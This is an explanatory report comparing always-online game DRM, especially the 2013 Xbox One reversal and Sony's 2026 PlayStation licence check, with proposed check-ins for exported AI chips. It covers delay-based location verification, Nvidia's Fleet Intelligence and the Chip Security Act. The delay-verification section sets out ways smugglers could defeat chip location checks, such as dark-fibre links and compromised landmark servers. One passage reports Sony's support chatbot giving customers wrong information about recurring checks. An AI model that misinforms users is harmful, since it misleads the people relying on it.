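# Always-online DRM as a precedent for mandatory AI chip check-ins

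## What a check-in is, and which ones AI chips face

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical limits that a seller builds into a product to control how buyers use it. A film that plays only on approved devices has DRM, and so does a game that will not start from a copied disc. From about 2000 onward, many sellers made their products contact the maker's server over the internet to confirm that the buyer held a valid licence. Buyers of games, consoles and professional software have argued with sellers over these checks ever since, mostly because a failed check can lock out someone who paid.

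A related demand now applies to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers still get some of them there. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, announced that certain foreign customers must install software that can show where their chips are. Days later Congress nearly passed a law requiring some form of tracking on every advanced AI chip sent abroad. How much we can learn about these demands from the disputes over always-online DRM depends on what kind of check each involves.

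### How often a product makes contact, and what happens when it can't

Activation is a single online check when the buyer first installs or sets up a product. Owners of Microsoft's Windows XP, released in 2001, activated their copy once, over the internet or by telephone, and could normally stay offline from then on.

A check-in is a repeated contact that confirms a licence, an identity or a location. Microsoft originally planned for the Xbox One to contact the company once every 24 hours, but it withdrew the plan in 2013 before the console went on sale.

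An always-online product needs an internet connection the whole time someone is using it. Blizzard's 2012 computer game *Diablo III* removes players from the game when their connection drops, even if they are playing alone.

Telemetry is data about a product's own operation, such as crash counts or temperatures, that the product sends to its maker but doesn't need to send in order to work. Firefox, for example, sends usage statistics to its developer, Mozilla, but loads pages just as well if the user turns this off.

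These words describe how often contact happens, but the consequence of a failed contact matters more to the owner. A reporting check-in only passes on information, so if it fails, the recipient lacks a record and the product keeps working. An enforcing check-in is required for the product to keep working, and missing one limits or stops it. Either kind can be frequent or rare. A machine that reports every minute may never inconvenience its owner, while one that needs permission once a year can still stop working at a bad time.

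The famous DRM disputes concern enforcing check-ins. When the server for an enforcing check-in goes down, paying customers can't use what they bought. A customer who removes the check gets a product that works better than the original. If a reporting check-in goes down, the collector loses some data, and only someone with an identity or location to hide gains by defeating it.

Two numbers determine how harsh an enforcing check-in is. The check-in interval is the longest time allowed between successful check-ins, and the grace period is the extra time the product keeps working after a missed one. If the interval is T days and the grace period is G days, the product stops T + G days after its last successful check-in. For example, software might have a 30-day interval and contact the server only on the day the interval runs out, with customers' due dates spread evenly over the month. With no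 grace period, a one-day server outage would stop the software for about one customer in thirty. With a 24-hour interval and no grace period, the same outage would stop it for nearly all of them. With a 30-day interval and a week's grace, the outage would stop it for no one, but a copy whose licence has lapsed could keep running for up to 37 days.

Reporting check-ins also have an interval, which determines how long the collector can go without noticing a problem. If chips report every 90 days, a chip that leaves its data center the day after a report can be gone for 89 days before it misses the next report.

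### Why Washington wants to know where exported chips are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides who may buy advanced AI chips abroad. Its control is strongest at the moment of export. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, some through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and some through a few large distributors, which mostly pass them to smaller resellers scattered around the world. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to send the chips somewhere forbidden. Export officials call it diversion when a chip goes to a place or user that its export terms rule out.

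Nobody has a firm count of diverted chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a pro-tracking advocacy page, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Documented cases are far smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* summarises an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work) moving along regional trade routes. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The gap between $13.4 million and several billion supports the case for tracking, because it reflects how little of the trade investigators can see, but it is also a reason to treat the larger figure with care.

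Court cases have kept the subject before Congress. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A November 2025 indictment concerned routes through Thailand and Malaysia. In November 2026, the debate became much more heated after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a register of restricted buyers.

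One of these cases shows why officials want something better than in-person inspections. According to the indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the smugglers shipped the real servers to China and left non-working replicas for inspectors to count, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. BIS is also short of people and money. The administration asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would close the gap. A check that runs automatically and can't be passed with a sticker is appealing for both reasons.

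Location tracking would give Washington only part of the information it wants, though. A Chinese company can rent time on chips that sit legally in a Malaysian data center without importing anything. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, but location tracking would not detect it.

### Delay-based location verification

The best-developed proposal for a network check on chips estimates where a chip can be from how fast it answers a server at a known place. It relies on attestation, a cryptographic proof, made with a key inside the chip, of which chip it is and what firmware it runs. Modern AI chips already have this feature, because cloud customers use it to confirm that they are running on genuine hardware. A single test goes like this:

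1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known address, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before and starts a clock. The number must be fresh, or somebody could play back an old recorded answer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. The server checks the signature against its record for that particular chip. A stand-in computer close to the landmark cannot produce the signature. All it can do is forward the number to the real chip and wait for the answer, which takes longer.
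3. The server stops the clock when the signed answer arrives. The elapsed time is the round-trip time.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. No signal outruns light, so an answer that comes back quickly must have come from nearby.

If the round trip takes t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no further away than v × t ÷ 2, because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then within 500 km at fibre speed, and within 750 km even at the vacuum speed of light. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. It might be in Singapore, in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra, and this one measurement is not enough to determine which.

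The measured travel time includes the time the chip spends computing the signature and any delay from network congestion. Both make the circle larger than it should be. They can make a compliant chip look far away, but they cannot make a distant chip look close, which is the error an export officer would worry about. A nearer landmark allows a smaller circle. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Light in fibre travels that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so such accuracy requires a landmark in the same metropolitan area and a good correction for signing time.

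Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat. The owner of a diverted chip can send its traffic along a roundabout path to increase the delay. This hides the chip's position but leaves the chip unconfirmed, which may attract an inspector. Shortening the delay is more useful to a smuggler, who could do it by using fast private links over unused ("dark") fibre or by taking control of a landmark server.

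The dark-fibre trick matters only if the verifier assumes that signals travel more slowly than they can. Ordinary internet traffic takes longer than light would through a straight fibre, because cables take detours and routers queue packets. A verifier that calibrates to ordinary traffic might count each millisecond of round trip as 60 km of distance, although the physical limit in fibre is 100 km. A chip on a straight private line could then be two-thirds further away than the estimate. Using the physical limit closes this gap but enlarges the circle around each landmark where the chip could be, which is why the recommendation is to place landmarks densely near countries with a high risk of diversion. A compromised landmark is a worse problem, because whoever controls its clock can report any round-trip time.

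The cost to the chipmaker is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmark servers. These figures exclude what customers would spend to open a path from their servers to a landmark, and what BIS would spend to investigate chips that fail the check. The technique is new, but a rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software on the same principle, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first.

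A chip can answer a challenge only when it has power and a network connection, and a more precise clock won't change that. The method therefore can't locate a chip in a shipping container, a warehouse or a server that is switched off, and diverting a chip on the way to its first data center triggers no alert. A chip that has never answered may be in a crate, on a shelf of spare parts or in Shenzhen. Its failure to answer is informative only if a registry records which chips should be answering and by when, which again requires a check-in interval. Avellar and Grunewald's scheme leaves the timing to BIS, which would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a test.

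For chips that are off, one proposal is a cruder check in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace failed chips, so a few extra removals would be a small addition. In one study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

Delay-based verification, as described, is a reporting check-in, because none of its four steps affects the chip's ability to compute. Engineers could turn it into an enforcing check-in by attaching a consequence to a failed test, so that a chip outside its approved region slows down or stops. This is usually called geofencing.

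### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor large numbers of GPUs and made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news report, describes the agent as open-source, read-only software that takes readings from the hardware and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two most recent chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also produce an attestation that the components are genuine and correctly configured.

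The readings are mostly maintenance data. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* lists utilisation, temperature and power consumption for the main components, driver and operating system versions, the result of a GPU integrity check, and fault alerts. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. Nothing on the list shows what model a customer is training, although a year of power and utilisation readings does show when its machines were busy.

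The guide describes a weaker location check than the announcements might suggest. Its dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", which stand for data centers, states or countries. A newly enrolled machine appears as unassigned, and the customer's own administrator assigns it to a zone, so a smuggler could enter a false location. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also built software that estimates a machine's position from network delay, which would be much stronger evidence than a label the customer chose. Any judgement of the new requirement depends on which method Nvidia will use to check geography during audits, and according to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not explained this.

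Nvidia's manual for the agent, *Usage*, is the best guide to what happens when contact fails. To enrol a machine, the customer exchanges a key for a token, which the agent stores and uses whenever it sends data. A single command undoes this by erasing the token and the addresses of Nvidia's servers, and the agent then sends nothing until somebody enrols the machine again. The manual's list of the command's effects includes no change to the GPUs.

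The agent can also run offline at sites without a network connection, writing its readings to ordinary CSV or JSON files for a period the operator chooses. These files could help a customer show an auditor what it owns, but they cannot show where the machine was in the way a timed answer can, because no one at the other end timed a response.

According to its documentation, Fleet Intelligence is a reporting check-in that the customer can switch off. At first it was optional for everyone. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that later in 2026 Nvidia told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they must enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Other customers could still refuse, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

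The 30 November announcement went further. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The requirement is meant to provide information about where products are for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

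As of early December, Nvidia had given no start date for this requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it had disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for refusing. The most plausible penalty is commercial. Nvidia might put a neocloud that won't enrol at the back of the queue for the next generation of chips, while the chips the neocloud already owns run as before. This differs from an enforcing check-in in two ways that matter for the comparison with DRM. A server failure at Nvidia can't stop a customer's work, and the two sides have time to talk if they disagree about compliance.

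Coverage is also partial. Nvidia counts more than 100,000 enrolled GPUs, which is fewer than the advocates estimate were smuggled in 2024 alone. Smuggled chips are presumably the least likely to be enrolled.

### The Chip Security Act

A US legal requirement would apply to customers that Nvidia's own policy does not cover. Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, and according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker (*Chip Security Act*), the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) classed the bill as a mandate on private companies that would cost them less than the statutory threshold.

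Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In early December 2026 Maggie Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the measure in the final package, along with two others on chip exports to China. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

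Her sources described the changes to the bills as minimal, but the negotiators had not yet released the final text that Congress will vote on. The wording described here comes from the 28 June 2026 version of Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which appears to be the form in which he offered the measure for the House defence bill. The final version may differ in important ways.

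The bill's central provision says the Secretary of Commerce must require any covered chip sent abroad to carry a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The bill defines this term broadly. It includes periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, and periodic written confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable. (The bill calls these confirmations "attestations", but they are statements signed by a company, not cryptographic attestations.) It also includes "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", which is the bill's term for the delay method, and anything else that Commerce finds convincing.

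Only the landmark test involves a chip contacting a server. Commerce may choose different mechanisms for different regions and customers, and could in principle carry out the whole Act with auditors and paperwork. A data center with no outside connection, which is common for sensitive work, could comply through audits. Calling the Act a mandate for check-ins therefore assumes that Commerce will use the landmark test, which is a reasonable guess because there are few auditors and the landmark servers look cheap.

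The requirements are narrower than some of the debate implies. They cover data center chips, but not ordinary processors, network switches, or chips inside the United States. They do not direct Commerce to require location technology that needs physical changes to hardware, which makes any network check more likely to rely on software and firmware. Commerce may waive the requirements after 30 days' notice to Congress if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness and that foreign chips outside the rules are available in significant numbers.

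The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Step in the June 2026 text | Time allowed | If enacted in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms, then one a year for three years | 2 years | December 2028 |
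| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | up to December 2030 |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the bill's original text of May 2025 with the committee's version of March 2026. It quotes the clauses, though Rehman makes clear that hers is a layperson's reading. The committee's version requires the first mechanisms after a year instead of 180 days, and the assessment of stronger ones after two years instead of one. It also makes imposing the stronger mechanisms optional ("may"), whereas the original required it ("shall").

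The June text loosens the bill further compared with the March clauses that Rehman quotes. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, whereas under the June text the rule "may include" such a duty. The March text also required Commerce to secure verification "to the maximum extent practicable", a standard that the June text replaced with consistency with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. If those changes survive, even the reporting in a reporting check-in will be at the Secretary's discretion.

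The clause on kill switches has attracted the most attention, and people on both sides tend to overstate it. It is one of the bill's rules of construction, which limit how the rest may be interpreted. Under it, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, writing about an earlier text with the same core wording, says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. On a plain reading, the clause only makes clear that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require one. Another rule in the same list preserves any other enforcement authority Commerce already has under export law, and the later assessments must examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, a phrase broad enough to include methods that switch a chip off.

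A court might well read the clause as a ban in practice, since an agency that imposed a kill switch under this section would have trouble pointing to its authority. Either way, AI chips face the same check-ins for now. The mechanisms that the June text names all gather information, and a chip that fails any of them keeps running. A violation counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the people responsible face that law's penalties.

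### Licences that would stop a chip

Offline licensing is a research proposal for enforcing check-ins. A chip would work only while it held an unused allowance from a regulator or the maker. James Petrie's 2024 paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*, sets out one version.

In outline, the licensing authority signs a short digital message that grants one specific chip a fixed amount of use. The chip's firmware checks the signature, adds the allowance to a counter in protected memory, and subtracts from the counter as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives a new signed message. Each message works only once, so an owner cannot reuse it to refill the counter.

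Unlike always-online DRM, an "offline" licence doesn't require the chip to contact anyone, because an engineer can carry the message into the building on a memory stick. If a licence covers 1,000 hours of running, a chip in constant use has about six weeks before it needs another, and a server outage of a day or two in the meantime has no effect. The licence counts hours of running instead of calendar days, so a spare chip on a shelf uses up nothing. But if a renewal is missed, the chip stops working, as a game or console does when it misses a required check-in. Whoever signs the licences can also stop the chip deliberately by declining to sign the next one.

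Delay-based verification and offline licensing therefore have different weaknesses. Timing a chip's answer locates the chip only if it is running and connected, so it can't find one in a crate. Offline licensing doesn't reveal where a chip is, but it makes a chip stolen before its first allowance useless to the thief. A diverted chip with some allowance left will work only until that runs out, unless its new owner finds a way around the counter. Petrie argued that existing chips might support a firmware version of offline licensing within about a year, provided that they could verify their firmware, refuse to roll back to an older version and keep a counter in secure memory. He added that Nvidia's H100 appeared from public documents to have all three features. He also acknowledged that, without hardware changes, a physical attack on the chip could defeat the firmware version, though repeating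 such an attack across thousands of chips might be difficult.

In the June text, Congress did not direct Commerce to require anything of this kind, and the Nvidia tool does not do it. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

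## Customer tolerance: the Xbox One reversal and its counterexamples

Foster's proposed operating licence would make a machine its owner has already paid for depend on another party's continued approval. Microsoft planned something similar for the Xbox One in 2013 and dropped it within weeks, after prospective customers responded angrily. Reporters still compare new online checks with the Xbox One's, usually on the understanding that customers refused to put up with it.

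Customer tolerance here means what buyers do when a product comes with a check. They can complain, cancel, switch to a rival, or pay and put up with it. Complaining takes little effort, and plenty of people complain and buy the product anyway. *Diablo III* sold millions of copies while players protested against its always-online rule. Cancelling means doing without the product, and switching is possible only if somebody else sells a close substitute, which Photoshop users had trouble finding when Adobe moved to subscriptions in 2013. Of the people who pay and put up with a check, some don't mind it, some mind but have no better option, and many have never noticed it because it succeeds in the background.

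How loudly customers protest is therefore weak evidence of what they will tolerate. Healthy sales aren't much better evidence unless we know what sales would have been without the check, and nobody has that comparison for the Xbox One. But Microsoft published its plan and its reversal in some detail, so we can see what buyers objected to and what they got instead.

### Microsoft's plan

On 4 April 2013, almost seven weeks before Microsoft unveiled the console, a video game website reported that it would not work without a constant internet connection. Dedicated players reacted angrily. Roese and Meagher (2014) point out in *Xbox One*, a business-school case study, that the city-building game *SimCity* had failed badly under an always-online rule earlier in 2013.

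Microsoft unveiled the Xbox One on 21 May without clearly explaining its internet requirement. In written answers, it said the console didn't have to be always connected but did require an internet connection. A reporter then asked Phil Harrison, a Microsoft vice president, how long somebody could play a single-player game offline. "I believe it's 24 hours," he replied, according to Kotaku's *Xbox One Does Require Internet Connection, Can’t Play Offline Forever*. It was still unclear what would happen to a player who missed a day.

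Harrison was describing a daily check-in, a much lighter requirement than the constant connection in the April report. Few people distinguished between the two. Even Roese and Meagher's summary describes the May announcement as confirming an always-on connection.

Microsoft (2013) published the terms on 6 June. People could play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or for one hour if they logged in on somebody else's console to use their own game library. After that, no game would run until the console reconnected, although live television, Blu-ray films and DVDs would still work. A household whose broadband failed on Friday evening would have lost access to its games by Saturday evening, including those that made no use of the internet.

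Microsoft gave several reasons for wanting a connected console. The console would update its software automatically. Each game would be stored on both the hard drive and Microsoft's servers, so people could play at a friend's house without carrying discs. Developers could design persistent online worlds if they knew that every owner had broadband. None of these reasons explains why a single-player game should stop working after a day offline, but Microsoft's list of what the console would check when it connected does. The list included whether the owner had resold a game, traded it in or given it to a friend.

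Gaudiosi (2013), in *Microsoft Xbox*, quotes a fuller account from Michael Pachter, an analyst at Wedbush Securities. According to Pachter, Microsoft wanted people to switch instantly between games, television and video calls, which required games to run from the hard drive. But then the disc no longer proved ownership, because a buyer could install the game, pass the disc on, and keep playing.

Suppose Anna installs a game and sells the disc to Ben. Microsoft's records would move the licence to Ben, but Anna's console would keep running its copy until it next checked in. Both of them could play for up to a day if consoles had to check in every 24 hours, or up to a month if the interval were 30 days. The limit on other people's consoles was one hour, presumably because an owner who logged in at a friend's house could otherwise have had the same game running in two homes.

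A shorter interval between check-ins would have reduced Microsoft's losses from copying but increased customers' risk of being locked out. A regulator setting the length of a chip licence would face the same trade-off between limiting chip diversion and avoiding lockouts.

### Who objected, and to what

People with dependable broadband would hardly ever have noticed the daily check, but those without it could have lost the ability to play games. Kotaku's report on the May event already raised the case of people who play on military bases or in other places without internet. A soldier deployed to such a place for several months would have had a $499 console that played films but not games. Microsoft recommended a 1.5 Mbps connection, noted that the world average was 2.9 Mbps, and suggested mobile broadband where no cable was available. But people with below-average speeds could still fall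 short of the recommendation, and people with no connection could not check in at all.

The company's answers to these customers made things worse. After Microsoft's presentation at E3, the games industry's annual trade show, the head of its game studios, Phil Spencer, told reporters that the older Xbox 360 would suit people with no internet connection. Lang, in *Microsoft hypes next-gen Xbox One games at E3*, reports that the presentation did not mention the complaints about connectivity and used games or the privacy concerns about the console's camera. Roese and Meagher say that dismissive remarks by Don Mattrick, who ran Microsoft's entertainment business, had already sharpened the reaction.

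Soldiers were a small part of the market, but the online check would have made the Xbox One nearly useless to them. Microsoft's alternative was the Xbox 360, a console from 2005. If AI chips needed a check-in to keep working, data centers with no outside connection would be in much the same position, though the Chip Security Act leaves room for audits instead.

The limits on used games affected far more people, because they applied however good the owner's connection was. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft pulls a 180, says new Xbox One will work offline*, Microsoft had said that people could play used games for a fee set by game publishers. Even players who never lost their connection could therefore expect to pay more for games on the Xbox One. GameStop, the largest specialist retailer, made more than $1 billion from used games in the previous year, and the game developer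 Lorne Lanning told Gaudiosi that players counted on trading in old games to offset the $60 price of new ones.

### Sony's answer and the withdrawal

Sony was launching the PlayStation 4 in the same season. At E3 it announced that the console would play second-hand games and wouldn't need an always-on connection, and the audience cheered. It priced the console at $399, $100 less than Microsoft's. Sony then posted a video in which one executive showed how to share a PlayStation 4 game by handing the box to another. Rogelberg (2026), in *Once a champion for physical media*, recalls how warmly players received it.

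Microsoft withdrew the plan on 19 June, 13 days after publishing the terms and about five months before the console went on sale. Mattrick announced the new rules in a post. After connecting once to set up the console, owners could play any disc-based game offline for as long as they liked, and they could lend, resell, rent and give away discs as they did on the Xbox 360. Microsoft also dropped its regional restrictions, so games would run on any Xbox One console.

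Microsoft gave up some of what it had promised in May. Owners would have to keep the disc in the tray while they played, and nobody would be able to share or resell a downloaded game. It also dropped the planned family sharing and easier roaming. These losses followed from removing the check-ins. If consoles don't report who currently owns a game, something else has to prove it, and the disc does so without a server. The disc is in effect an offline licence, although, unlike the chip licences Petrie proposed, it never expires.

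Some Xbox customers may have preferred the original policy. It would have let a family with good broadband and several consoles use its game library on any of them, an option lost in the reversal. These customers' preferences hardly featured in the debate, perhaps because Microsoft had spent more effort announcing the restriction than explaining the benefits it made possible.

### Whether customers rejected the check-in

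Microsoft's reversal is the best evidence that customer opposition to the Xbox One's DRM threatened sales. A company doesn't normally rewrite the rules for its most important product five months before launch unless it expects the old ones to hurt sales.

Direct evidence on sales is poor. P.J. McNealy, an analyst at Digital World Research, told Gaudiosi that the pre-order numbers "couldn't have been pretty", but he was guessing. Gaudiosi also cites unnamed sources who had the PlayStation 4 outselling the Xbox One two to one on Amazon after E3. Even if that ratio was right, the PlayStation 4 was $100 cheaper, at $399, and had neither the Xbox One's check-in nor its limits on used games, so we can't tell how many buyers left because of the check.

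Another analyst, Billy Pidgeon, thought the anger over Microsoft's licence checks would not have significantly affected launch sales of either console, though ignoring it could have slowed sales over 2014. After Microsoft dropped the check, Pachter forecast that by the end of 2014 it would sell 14 million Xbox Ones and Sony would sell 16 million PlayStation 4s. The check itself therefore can't explain the gap, although lingering distrust might explain part of it. Jeremy Miller of DFC Intelligence pointed to the price difference, which the reversal did not change.

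The used-game limits make the episode harder still to interpret. Mattrick's post lists the freedom to lend, share and resell games first among the things customers had asked for, and then says that offline play was "also important". The audience at Sony's presentation cheered both promises together. The daily check also existed largely to enforce the limits on moving games between people. Microsoft never announced a daily check that left second-hand games alone. If it had, the soldiers would have been just as badly off, but most other players would have had much less to complain about.

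It was also unusually easy for customers to refuse the check-in. They hadn't bought the console yet, so they had no game library to lose, and Sony was releasing a comparable machine at about the same time for $100 less. Their protest shows only that people reject an inconvenience when they lose nothing by avoiding it. It would be more informative to know what they would have done if Sony had imposed the same rule.

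Microsoft withdrew the rule before any customer had lived with the check. Buyers were reacting to how they expected it to affect them, and some had formed that expectation from the April report that the console would need a constant connection. We don't know how often households would have been locked out, or whether people would have stopped thinking about the rule after a quiet first month. Experience could also have turned more customers against it, for example if Microsoft's servers had failed on Christmas morning. The 2013 protest therefore doesn't show whether customers would have tolerated the check in practice.

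After Microsoft withdrew the daily check, the Xbox One still had to connect once, at set-up. This was a minor chore for a soldier who unpacked the console at home, but it still required Microsoft's servers to be running when the owner first switched on the machine. Buyers who had fought the daily check seem to have accepted this one with little complaint.

### Sony's 2026 check on PlayStation purchases

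Sony faced a similar dispute 13 years later. According to Khaleej Times' *Sony responds to DRM concerns* (2026), a YouTuber called Modded Hardware noticed over the last weekend of April 2026 that newly bought PlayStation downloads displayed an expiry date. Players found a 30-day countdown on PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5 games, and many concluded that they would have to go online every month for as long as they owned a game.

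Sony's AI support chatbot strengthened that impression by telling customers that games bought after March 2026 would need periodic connections, according to Maruccia's *Sony's latest PlayStation DRM policy is causing widespread confusion*. The company itself said nothing for almost five days, by Push Square's count (2026). Meanwhile, players reminded Sony of 2013, when its E3 presentation showed the words "no check-ins" on screen, according to CGMagazine's *PlayStation License Checks Confirmed, Requires Forced 'Check Ins' Online Every 30 Days*.

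By 30 April, a Sony spokesperson had told the press that players could go on using their purchases as usual and that each game needed only a one-time online check to confirm its licence, "after which no further check-ins are required". The headline claim of a recurring 30-day check was therefore wrong. In the terms used for chips, Sony had added an activation to each purchase, though unusually it could happen some time after the customer had started playing.

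Sony didn't explain the countdown. The most detailed account comes from Andshrew, a ResetEra forum user who tested his own purchases. Until that spring, a console received a permanent licence file as soon as its owner bought a game. Now it receives a 30-day licence, and replaces it with a permanent one when it connects after the 14-day refund period ends.

His explanation is that Sony was closing a loophole. A customer could buy a game, copy the permanent licence off a hacked PlayStation 4, claim an automatic refund without having installed the game, and keep playing for free. Issuing the permanent licence only after the refund period would prevent this. VGC's *PlayStation finally explains 30-day timer for digital games* calls this the most popular theory and notes that Sony had not given a reason. The theory fits the observed timing well. Khaleej Times had earlier relayed an anonymous claim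 that the check was a bug, but Sony's confirmation of the check counts against that.

On this account a buyer has to connect once after the refund period ends and before the 30 days run out. Somebody who misses the window can't play the game offline until they connect again. According to indy100's *Sony shares statement on PlayStation Store digital license checks*, that one connection restores the game for good. The people at risk are again those who go somewhere without internet. A sailor who buys a game, starts it at home and joins a ship ten days later would lose access partway through the voyage and couldn't restore it until the next port. Sony's statement doesn't mention this case. Push Square noted that it was still unclear whether a connection on the day of purchase would count.

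Sony's check and the two versions of Microsoft's differ mainly in how often contact has to happen:

| Rule | Contact required | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, terms of 6 June 2013 | Every 24 hours, or every hour on another person's console | All games stop; television and films still work |
| Xbox One, from 19 June 2013 | Once, when setting up the console | Disc games work indefinitely |
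| PlayStation downloads, from spring 2026 | Once per game | The game stops after 30 days if the check never happens (players' tests) |
| PlayStation Plus Extra and Premium games | Renewal of a 14-day licence | The game stops when the licence runs out (forum tester) |

The last row is a counterexample to the idea that players won't accept recurring checks. The two higher tiers of PlayStation Plus, Sony's subscription service, include a catalogue of downloadable games. According to Andshrew, quoted in Wccftech's *Sony’s Controversial PlayStation DRM May Not Be What It Seemed*, these games already ran on 14-day licences before the dispute over purchases began. This is an enforcing check-in with a fairly short interval, but it caused far less trouble than a mistaken report of a 30-day one.

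The most likely reason is that subscribers know they are renting. They expect to lose access when they stop paying, and a periodic check is a natural way to find out whether they have stopped. Someone who has paid $70 for a game considers the purchase complete. If that is right, tolerance depends less on the interval between checks than on whether the check matches what customers think they bought. This complicates chip licensing, because a neocloud that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on processors will think of itself as their owner.

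### What PlayStation buyers did next

After Sony's explanation, some fans decided there had never been a problem. VICE's *PS5 DRM Is Real, But It’s Only For 14 Days* argued that the check was milder than people had feared but still a new restriction, and that Sony's claim that players could carry on "as usual" was a little misleading. Sony appears to have kept the check.

The dispute then widened to ownership in general. On 18 June four customers filed a class action in California, alleging that Sony hadn't made clear enough that a purchased download is only a licence. A 2024 state law requires sellers to say so in plain language. In July Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new PlayStation games from January 2028, which caused a bigger outcry than the licence check had. On 21 August Sony responded to the lawsuit by arguing that reasonable consumers could not have believed they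 were obtaining ownership of a digital game, according to Engadget's *'Reasonable' consumers know they don't own digital downloads, Sony says*. It also reminded customers by email that they hold licences. By 24 August some players had begun a week-long boycott, according to GAMINGbible's *PlayStation issues update on digital future as week-long console blackout gets underway* (2026). They were mainly protesting the end of discs.

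These complaints have not shown up in Sony's results. From July to September 2026 it sold 88.2 million full games for the PlayStation 4 and 5, up from 80.3 million a year earlier, according to Multiplayer.it's *Sony alza le stime per l'anno fiscale 2026*. KultureGeek's *PS5 : les ventes de consoles chutent* reports that downloads rose from 72% to 78% of those sales. Together the figures imply that sales of downloaded games, the kind that carry the new check, grew by about 19%, from about 58 million to 69 million, in the first full summer after Sony introduced it.

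PlayStation 5 sales did fall, from 4 million to 2.6 million. KultureGeek reports this alongside higher prices and a shortage of memory chips, which seem a much more likely cause than a licence check that most owners will complete without noticing. People who already owned a console were using it more. Mynavi News' *【決算深読み】強いエンタメ事業、ソニーが過去最高益をさらに上乗せへ* (2026), a Japanese report on the same results, gives 127 million active accounts in September, 7% more than a year earlier and a record for that month. Total playing time over the quarter rose by 4%.

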